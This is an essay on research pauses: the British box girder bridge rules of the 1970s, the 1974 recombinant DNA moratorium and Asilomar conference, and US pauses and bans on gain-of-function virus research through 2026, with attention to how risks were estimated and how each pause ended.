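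The largest known cost was at Milford Haven, where work stopped until October 1972. The original contract was for £2.1 million, with completion due in March 1971, but the bridge opened four years late and cost £11.83 million. Structurae attributes £7 million of the increase to design changes that followed from the committee's recommendations. Part of that £7 million paid for correcting a faulty design, which would have been necessary in any case.

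Nobody added up what the closures cost drivers. When an MP asked for a figure in July 1971, Walker replied that he was making no estimate, because protecting the public came first. That was a reason to accept the cost, but it didn't prevent him from estimating it. In Bristol, a delayed motorway bridge sent traffic over the Clifton Suspension Bridge, and the local MP complained of "massive traffic jams".

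Meanwhile, the government kept ordering box girder bridges. It awarded contracts for new ones in January 1972, seven months after the lane closures, and 28 were under construction for the department and local authorities by December (Hansard, 1972). Each bridge could open, or reopen fully, once engineers had shown that it met the rules or had strengthened it until it did, so simple bridges could return to normal quickly without waiting for the difficult ones.

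### Rules ahead of the research

The committee wrote its rules before it had the evidence to support them fully. Chatterjee, who worked for the transport department and helped manage the later research, writes that its members believed uneven plates and welding stresses greatly affected strength. But they found that nobody had measured the effect well enough, especially where stresses were complicated. They filled the gaps with assumptions and commissioned tests to check them.

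In these tests, researchers loaded ribbed panels, diaphragms, quarter-scale box girders and two almost full-size models until they collapsed. The results came in faster than anyone could analyse them, and the committee finished its final report in February 1973 without making full use of them. According to Hansard (1974), the department spent £2.28 million on bridge research over four years. That total included some work the committee used, but it also covered other subjects, including £315,000 for research on metal fatigue.

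In March 1972 The Guardian published articles questioning the rules. An MP told the Commons that research at Imperial College in London suggested the bridge surveys were "largely a waste of time". Page replied that the college itself had issued a statement supporting the rules. Merrison also wrote to the newspaper and advised ministers that no result so far had cast doubt on the rules or the strengthening already done. Page deplored the "unnecessary alarm" the articles had caused (Hansard, 1972).

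Chatterjee reviewed the rules on buckling the following year. He found that very flat welded plates were typically about 15 per cent stronger in tests than the rules predicted, but that for slightly uneven plates the rules gave strengths 20 to 30 per cent higher than the best available theory. The committee had also set strict limits on unevenness, about 1.5 millimetres for the panel in the earlier example. Yet putting larger bows or welding stresses into the committee's formula for the collapse of a single panel hardly changed the result.

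For a whole ribbed flange, the rules were too cautious by as much as 13 per cent. The committee treated a flange as having failed once the surface of its plate began to yield, although the plate could often carry much more load. It chose this limit because nobody had established how plates behave beyond it. Chatterjee also thought the rules too complex for design offices, since even the simplified version required several tables and graphs for one check. Walker had already told Parliament that engineers would need time to master them.

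The Guardian's critics therefore had reason to doubt the details, but the surveys were still worthwhile. Some bridges that needed only a little extra steel might have passed under better rules. A bridge that needed 50% more steel was probably too weak by any reasonable standard. Nobody can say how many repairs were unnecessary, because engineers would not test working bridges to failure.

A more radical article, *Box Girder Bridges*, argued that makers could not control the shape of very large, thin plates at all, so calculations for flat plates were no useful guide. It recommended using several smaller, stiffer boxes instead of one wide one. The committee, by contrast, considered box girders sound if they met its rules. Chatterjee's later work supports the committee, at least for plates of ordinary size. He measured the unevenness and welding stresses in four test boxes at Imperial College,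 and his theory predicted their collapse loads well. The theory also agreed with 36 tests on ribbed panels at Manchester.

### Independent checks and thicker plates

The committee did not think that better formulas would be enough. Although it found serious faults in West Gate's design, it considered the poor organisation and communication on the site more important for other projects. It recommended that engineers with no part in the project check both the finished design and the builder's method of erecting the bridge. Firth writes in *Learning from history* that British bridge engineers still use this system. He quotes Merrison's warning that no code or contract can guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence", though one can do a great deal to discourage them.

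Chatterjee's simpler rules for compressed flanges became the basis of the relevant clauses in a new British Standard. The 2018 paper on Merrison's influence criticises this standard, and the European one that followed, for simplifying the original rules too much. It advises engineers planning very large structures to go back to the research behind the codes, and Sibly and Walker's study of forgotten limits would suggest much the same.

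In May 1972 an MP asked what economic advantages box girders would still have once the committee had finished. A minister replied that the new design rules might have very little effect on weight and that box girders had a great future, according to Hansard (1972). Their use in Britain then declined for decades. *Best practices in the use of Steel Box Girders* (2013) attributes this to the collapses, the rules and rising manufacturing costs. Automatic welding machines also made I-shaped girders cheaper than box girders for spans of up to 100 metres, so box girders would probably have lost much of this market even without the rules.

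British designers who still used boxes generally chose thicker plates with fewer ribs, which made the bridges heavier but easier to build. That preference is now weakening. SteelConstruction.info's guidance note cites changing steel prices and the wish to cut carbon emissions as reasons. It also says the European rules usually allow a higher strength for ribbed plates than the British Standard did, and predicts that this will encourage a return to thinner plates.

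## The recombinant DNA moratorium and its aftermath, 1971 to 1982

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Most of the engineers' pauses followed a collapse or a crash, but no such experiment had harmed anyone. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Detailed safety rules then restricted the work for years, during which biologists learned most of what they now know about the hazard.

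### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the cell's main DNA. To splice a gene into a plasmid, a biologist uses the same enzyme to cut open the loop and to cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog, then mixes the pieces. Some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Bacteria that take up these loops copy them whenever they divide, and after 30 divisions one cell has about a billion descendants. The foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, in a bacterium with thousands of its own, so the result is far from being half frog, as Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

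The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, but other strains live in the human intestine, and *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. His student Janet Mertz planned to splice SV40 DNA into a plasmid and grow it in *E. coli*. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course run by Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, who telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, for most of the years that followed Pollack's call.

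Pollack feared that someone in the laboratory might swallow some of the bacteria, which might settle in the gut or pass their plasmids to bacteria already there. The viral genes might then reach human cells and cause cancer. Nobody knew how likely any of these steps was. Some evidence was reassuring: early polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40, and the several million people who received it showed no known change in cancer rates. But a gut bacterium that kept copying viral genes for years might have different effects from the virus itself.

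The first step, a laboratory worker becoming infected, was easy to imagine. Many of the people taking up the new methods were biochemists who had never learned to handle germs, the microbiologist Norton Zinder recalls in Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Researchers still sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. When Berg had his own staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had already infected them.

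Berg saw no real danger at first. He asked other scientists for their views, and in the autumn of 1971 he postponed the part of the work that would have put SV40 genes into bacteria. Mertz dropped the project. In April 1972 she found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it readily join. In early June she used it to make the hybrid she had planned to grow. At a meeting that August someone asked whether she had put it into *E. coli*, and she replied that she had destroyed it in an autoclave, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

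### From one laboratory to a worldwide request

Berg's decision bound only his own group. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the new method to join two plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. By March 1973 they had grown the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request in *Science*. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee.

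Meanwhile, the technique spread quickly. By October another of Berg's students had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria, without telling Berg. Scientists kept telephoning Berg to ask for materials. Berg later said that some of them had "some kind of horror experiment" in mind and had not thought about the risks at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974 and drafted a letter, which they released that July with four more signatures, including Cohen's and Boyer's. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give a bacterial strain a new antibiotic resistance, a new ability to make toxins, or a combination of resistances to medically useful antibiotics not found in nature. The second would join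 DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The letter was less strict about ordinary animal DNA. Its signers warned that animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, but they asked only that researchers "carefully" weigh such experiments. This allowed work that some signers were doing themselves. David Hogness, for example, was inserting random fragments of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria to find out what the genes did. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes a critic who said that the "incendiaries" had formed "their own fire brigade", a gibe that seemed aimed at Hogness in particular. It was unfair to some signers, including David Baltimore, who set aside his own plan to study poliovirus with the new technique.

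The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked scientists to wait until the hazards "have been better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed" to stop the molecules from spreading. Under the second condition, work could resume before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

No one had the power to enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reaches the same conclusion. The field was small, and many of its leading figures had signed the request. Most of its members depended on public grants, so a laboratory that openly went ahead had a lot to lose. The request was also fairly modest, since it covered two types of experiment and promised an international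 meeting within months.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, came to Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Sixteen journalists also came, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Three working groups had prepared recommendations, but they disagreed about how much caution was enough.

The group on plasmids proposed long and elaborate rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience of handling the germs that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. The group on animal viruses wrote only two pages, one of which was a dissent. The majority thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wanted the work to wait until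 biologists had also developed safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry spliced DNA into a cell. The third group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, considered some experiments too dangerous to do freely, but nobody could find a way to learn whether they were dangerous without doing them.

On the second day, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, urged biologists to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, since sealed rooms and careful habits might also fail. This approach became known as biological containment. A group of scientists stayed up that night and by morning had sketched a safer version of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria and can carry spliced DNA into them.

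On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the audience more determined to finish the job itself. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly with Brenner's proposal that work should resume with safeguards and that "the pause is over". They argued about the details until the lunch bell rang, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter seven months earlier.

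The moratorium therefore ended on the second of its two conditions. Biologists had a plan for preventing spread but had done hardly any new experiments on the hazard. Anderson and a colleague did present evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report included calculations on the same point. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for people to think these through. Most participants specialized in genes, and whether a laboratory bacterium could start an epidemic was largely a question for other fields.

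### How the rules matched containment to risk

An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted its statement as interim rules. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a physical containment level (P1 to P4) and a biological containment level (EK1 to EK3).

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
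| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary *E. coli* K-12 |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one cell in 100 million survives outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety feeding tests on animals have confirmed |

The reasoning behind the two scales can be put as a product:

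chance of harm ≈ chance of escape × chance of surviving outside × chance that the spliced DNA does damage

Physical containment lowers the first factor, and biological containment lowers the second. Nobody could measure the third, so the committee guessed at it and required stricter containment where the guess was high. It treated DNA from mammals as more suspect than DNA from simpler creatures because mammalian DNA seemed more likely to harbour viruses that could infect people. "Shotgun" experiments, which spliced fragments from an animal's whole genome without knowing what was in them, also caused concern.

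A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a ten-millilitre spill releases about ten billion. If they belong to an EK2 strain, around 100 survive. Even one survivor could in principle multiply, so the more worrying experiments needed special rooms as well as weakened bacteria.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the barriers fail independently, but people can defeat more than one at a time. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher working on the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. According to Yi, he did not know that approval and certification were different. By 1977 the episode had become a rumour about the accidental creation of an unkillable virus.

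### Testing the fear on mice

A group at the NIH that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe carried out the most direct test of Pollack's fear. They spliced DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into plasmids and, in a second set of experiments, into a phage. They grew the recombinants in weakened K-12, gave them to mice and looked for infection. Polyoma infects mice so easily that the mice should have become infected if a gut bacterium could pass on a tumour virus.

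The results came out in 1979. Intact recombinant plasmids infected no mice. In the phage system, the spliced DNA was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus. One likely reason is that polyoma DNA normally forms a closed circle, and splicing breaks the circle open and fills the gap with bacterial DNA.

The group also tested the viral DNA without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect them. Animals that swallowed at least a thousand times that amount did not become infected. Pollack's chain of events ran through the gut, so this result was reassuring too.

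Critics saw the same experiments as a warning. Some of the spliced DNA had infected animals when the researchers injected it, so bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus, even if only rarely. According to a column in Grist, the historian Susan Wright found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned the test. The column says they chose weakened bacteria over strains more likely to thrive in animals, partly because an alarming result might bring regulation. One of them called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column also says that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. That last claim is hard to accept, since the group's main papers appeared in *Science*.

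Splicing the virus's DNA into a phage had produced something far less infectious than the whole virus, which laboratories already handled. That difference is large enough to answer much of the criticism. Using weakened bacteria was also a reasonable way to test the rules, which required such bacteria for the riskier work. But it was a poor test of what a vigorous gut strain might do, and the transcript suggests that some of the planners knew this. Critics also pointed to trials in which weakened strains survived in people better than predicted. An experiment with one virus also provided little evidence about toxin genes, which the 1974 letter had put in a separate category.

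### Relaxing the rules

The NIH had begun to loosen its rules before the polyoma results appeared. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Much of their reasoning resembled calculations that the participants at Asilomar had passed over two years earlier. The two meetings differed mainly in who attended and how long they had to think.

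Changing the rules still took another eighteen months. The NIH published a 136-page proposal in the government's official register, sent it to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revision of December 1978 lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also gave outsiders a larger role on the committees and, for the first time, set out a procedure for further changes. After that the NIH amended the rules about every three months. The National Academies later reported that most experiments needed only the lowest level of both kinds of containment.

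By about 1982 little central oversight was left. Some of the Asilomar organisers had by then proposed making the rules voluntary and abolishing the NIH committee they had helped to create. The NIH kept the committee and a shorter set of rules, which remained compulsory for institutions that took its money.

Unlike the Comet, which stayed on the ground until engineers had explained the crashes, recombinant DNA research resumed after a short moratorium, under restrictions that lasted longer. Experience under those restrictions made it possible to relax them. By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers had made millions of different recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. That record depended partly on the restrictions, at least at first, so it cannot show that the early experiments would have been equally safe without them. It became better evidence of safety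 as laboratories continued working under weaker rules.

### What the delay cost

The best-known estimate of the delay comes from LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he writes that Asilomar and the committee together probably set research back by no more than two or three years. He gives no calculation, and he was judging a system he had helped to run, but the timing of early results makes his figure plausible. By 1979, five years after Berg's letter, researchers had announced bacteria that made human insulin.

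Walters thinks the strictness of the first rules did less damage than the lack of any clear way to revise them. Under the 1976 guidelines, a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining by early 1979 that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

The episode was hard on some of the people involved. Berg's group had most of the tools for copying foreign genes in bacteria by mid-1972, but Cohen and Boyer did it first, with plasmids that raised fewer fears. Mertz left gene splicing. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978, while also running the NIH. In 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

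Much of what Berg disliked came from local and national politics. In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for higher-risk work, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggested that Harvard's scientists might make a monster. The city council halted all research at levels P3 and P4 and appointed a board of residents, among them a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After dozens of hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. Distillations puts the halt at three months and Talbot at six, but the council did not adopt its final rules until February 1977, about seven months after the first vote.

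The board reached a conclusion close to that of the experts at Asilomar, which suggests that non-specialists could have taken part earlier without stopping the research. The case also shows that a local ban could lead to a workable rule. Other towns then adopted their own rules, and Berg travelled around the country trying to prevent stricter ones. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, but none became law.

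It is hard to say whether the 1974 letter caused this trouble or reduced it. Watson thought the scientists had frightened the public for nothing, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Walters argues that raising the alarm early earned biologists trust, which they would have lost if the public had learned of the risks some other way. Both may be partly right. The letter drew attention to the technique, but biologists were already discussing its hazards in print, and a newspaper would probably have reported them soon.

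Asilomar had some lasting benefits, however large the original risk was. According to Grace, Berg counted better laboratory safety among its most important results. Mouth pipetting, for example, was also unsafe with natural viruses.

### A patent filed during the moratorium

In June 1974, a month before the letter he had signed was published, Cohen described the gene-splicing method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar. The university's licensing manager acknowledged that it might look bad to seek ownership of a technique while advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. Few people at Asilomar knew about the application, and when a former collaborator asked Cohen about it there, he refused to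 discuss it.

Stanford argued that a patent would serve safety, because it could require companies that bought licences to follow the NIH rules. The argument had some merit, since those rules bound only institutions with federal funding. Boyer helped to found the company Genentech in April 1976, before the first guidelines came out. In the end, companies complied largely by choice. By 1983, 51 of them had registered safety committees with the NIH, and firms submitted plans for making insulin and growth hormone in large volumes. They had good commercial reasons to comply, because an accident or a scandal could have brought the legislation that Congress had failed to pass.

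Some of the people deciding how risky the work was stood to gain from it, in reputation if not in money, and most of the others did not know about the financial interest. This does not show that the moratorium was a cover for business. The letter named hazards that its signers took seriously, and several of them, including Berg, disliked the patent.

### Hindsight, and who set the agenda

The fear of a cancer-causing gut bacterium turned out to be exaggerated, but that doesn't settle whether biologists were right to stop in 1974. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the harm that never appeared and the medicines that did, because nobody at the time could have known about either. Given what biologists did know, a seven-month pause was worth accepting to avoid even an unlikely epidemic. The years of rules that followed are harder to defend in full, particularly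 from the Falmouth meeting to the end of 1978.

Fredrickson himself objects more sharply in the preface to his memoir, writing that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The NIH virologists were planning the polyoma test in 1976 but did not publish results until 1979. Biologists could have asked for that test in their first letter and given it top priority. They did ask the NIH in that letter to oversee experiments on the hazards, but the guidelines came first, and the NIH did not issue a formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979.

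Other critics cared more about who was deciding than about the bacteria. At the opening of Asilomar, Baltimore announced that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to talk about eugenics and control over research, but left him out. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter. Two years later, Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* still held that the eventual uses of the technology were probably a more serious threat than laboratory accidents.

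Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, made a similar point directly to the scientists. "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," he said, arguing that weighing risks against benefits was a decision for society.

The organisers had a practical reason for a narrow agenda. The participants barely agreed on laboratory precautions in three and a half days, and they would almost certainly not have agreed on eugenics or biological weapons as well. If the moratorium had depended on agreement about those questions, it might never have ended. But leaving them out in 1975 did not ensure that anyone would take them up properly later, and the NIH committee at first consisted entirely of scientists. On weapons, at least, Baltimore was still saying forty years later that natural organisms were more promising than engineered ones, according to Grace's study comparing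 Asilomar with preparations for advanced AI.

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists. They put biological weapons on the programme this time, along with artificial intelligence and synthetic cells, including the proposed mirror bacteria. Participants produced separate appeals, each with its own supporters, instead of a single statement for everyone to vote on.

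## The pauses in research on enhanced viruses, 2012 to 2026

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses and other microbes, sometimes making them more infectious or more harmful. They do this to learn how natural strains might become dangerous and to prepare vaccines, but critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers paused some of this work for a year from January 2012, and the US government stopped paying for some of it in 2014 and again in 2025. The first two pauses ended once officials had agreed on a way to review the research, although nobody had settled how likely it was to cause a pandemic.

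### Sixty days that lasted a year

In late 2011 news spread that two groups had made H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary moratorium on such work. It was to last 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The researchers said they needed to explain the benefits of the work and that governments needed time to decide how to handle it. They did not propose to learn more about the danger, so the moratorium only marginally counts as a pause to build understanding. As with the moratorium before Asilomar, nobody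 could enforce it, but the field was small and its leaders had signed.

The researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013. They wrote that it had achieved its aims in some countries, and that colleagues elsewhere should wait until their own governments had decided. The United States, which paid for much of the work, had not yet decided. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the US government released two documents on its new policies on 21 February. The condition for restarting was therefore a set of rules. The year of discussion had produced hardly any new evidence on how often people in high-security laboratories become infected.

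### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make such mistakes.

That October the White House stopped funding new studies that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread among mammals through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to halt voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). SARS and MERS are diseases caused by coronaviruses, and MERS was then killing people in the Middle East. Kawaoka said he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about those under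 way, as Greenfieldboyce (2014) reported.

This time, the purpose of the pause was to learn more about the risks. The NIH said in a statement, reprinted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, that these risks "need to be understood better" and that it would observe the pause until a broad review was complete.

The pause stopped 21 projects, according to NIH director Francis Collins. Ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, later received exemptions. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop mice for testing drugs and vaccines, and they complained that the pause had stopped work aimed at an ongoing outbreak. The NIH evidently accepted part of the complaint, since it granted the first exemptions within about two months. The other 11 projects faced a wait of up to three years, about as long as many young scientists' research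 posts last.

### How the government tried to measure the risk

The NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, about $1 million to assess the risks and benefits. By then scientists were already arguing over the probabilities. In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby started from past records, which suggested a 0.2 per cent chance that a high-security laboratory would have an accidental infection in a given year. They put the chance that such an infection would spread around the world at between 5 and 60 per cent. For a laboratory working on a deadly flu virus that spreads easily, the yearly chance of starting a pandemic was therefore between

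0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01 per cent and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.12 per cent

Fouchier replied in the same journal that records from other laboratories were a poor guide to the risk at his own, which had extra barriers and vaccinated staff. He calculated that an outbreak from his laboratory could be expected less than once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years, a rate more than three million times as high as his.

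Fouchier had a point about using averages, but his figure is hard to believe because he assumed that separate barriers fail independently. The reasoning behind the 1976 containment rules relied on the same assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their figure on a small number of recorded infections, in laboratories that mostly worked on other germs.

Gryphon did not try to settle the argument. Its analysts concluded that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to support a reliable estimate of how often accidents would infect someone. They relied mainly on comparisons instead. They modelled how an infection might leave a laboratory, whether local health measures would contain it and how far it would spread if they did not. Then they compared the results for altered viruses with those for natural strains. In simplified form, the comparison is

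relative risk = (e × s₁ × d₁) / (e × s₂ × d₂) = (s₁ × d₁) / (s₂ × d₂)

Here e is the chance that an accident infects someone, s is the chance that the infection then escapes control, and d is the expected number of deaths if it does. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the altered and the natural virus. If people handle both with equal care, e cancels out, so its value isn't needed.

This allows a comparison but leaves out the number that Fouchier and his critics were arguing about. Suppose an altered virus is twice as likely as the natural one to escape control and would kill five times as many people, so its relative risk is 10. That ratio is the same whether the natural virus poses a negligible risk in the laboratory or is already too dangerous to keep there. Ten times the risk may still be acceptable in the first case, but in the second the altered virus is much worse.

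Gryphon finished its report of more than a thousand pages in 2016. It found that many kinds of alteration added little to the existing risk of laboratory work with natural strains. A minority could add a lot, especially those that made a virus spread more easily. The analysts described the benefits in words because they could not measure the value of a better vaccine on the same scale as the risk of a pandemic. The study therefore helped officials decide which projects to examine closely, but it could not show whether any project's benefits outweighed its risk.

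### A procedure in place of an answer

In May 2016 the government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that a small group of the most worrying experiments get extra review before being funded. The White House issued guidance for these reviews in January 2017. In December the health department adopted a review procedure, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. A panel within the department would now consider whether a proposed project could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether a safer method would work equally well. Ordinary surveillance and vaccine production did not need this review.

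Unlike the earlier moratorium, the pause had taught officials something useful, since the review focused on the kinds of work that Gryphon had found riskiest. But the research resumed because the government had a process for making decisions, even though it still did not know how often accidents happen. Gryphon had identified that gap, and research on human error could have begun to fill it.

Critics soon objected that the procedure was secret. By early 2019 the panel had approved projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, and the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it. Officials replied that proposals contain confidential details and unpublished ideas. That is a good reason to withhold parts of an application, but a weaker one for withholding the panel's reasoning. Critics also thought the definition was too narrow and objected that the panel saw only the projects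 the funding agency chose to send it.

In 2022 scientists at Boston University altered the virus that causes COVID-19. The NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. In mice, the altered virus was less lethal than the original but more lethal than the milder variant that supplied part of it. Headlines described it as a deadly new strain. Whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which strain was used for comparison, and Gryphon's method had the same weakness.

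### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 suspensions

The pandemic, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, led the White House to rewrite the rules in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under a proposal that had alarmed scientists a year earlier.

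Both sides liked much of the policy. Lipsitch graded it A minus, though he complained that the public would still learn little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Lipsitch, Inglesby and Anita Cicero later argued in the New York Times that the policy would do much to improve oversight, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

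The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order defined this research by the effects it might have on any microbe or toxin, instead of naming three viruses as the 2014 pause had, so someone had to review the grants and decide which ones it covered.

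Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list. In a statement carried in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that the staff had acted inappropriately in making that judgement and that the order required a temporary pause of every project on the full list.

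More than 40 awards lost their funding, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. At least 22 of the awards that lost funding were for tuberculosis research, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen, according to a *Science* report translated in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

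NIH staff had the expertise to separate tuberculosis research from work on pandemic flu. The NIH could fairly say that a pause loses its point if the people running the programme exempt their own projects first, but an outside panel could have checked the staff's list of exemptions within weeks. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology led a letter of protest that called the suspended work essential to public health and pointed out that it already went through close review.

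### The ban of 2026

The replacement policy took more than 14 months instead of 120 days. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a microbe that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if that result could seriously harm society. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, the project goes to a new independent body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

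The policy partly addresses each of the critics' complaints. It covers all microbes, and the agency that pays for the work is no longer the only judge of its risk. The new body must name its members and publish a yearly report. Institutions that receive federal money for biology must also report risky work paid for from other sources, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. But the government cannot stop private research this way. Laboratories without federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, and a complete halt would need a new law, according to a footnote in the policy.

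Lipsitch was nevertheless much less pleased than in 2024. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the policy could turn out to be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports his view. Work counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and according to another footnote, these should be weighed against any help the work gives to new medicines. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the ban covers the same project. Gronvall thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out, in the *Science* report, that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

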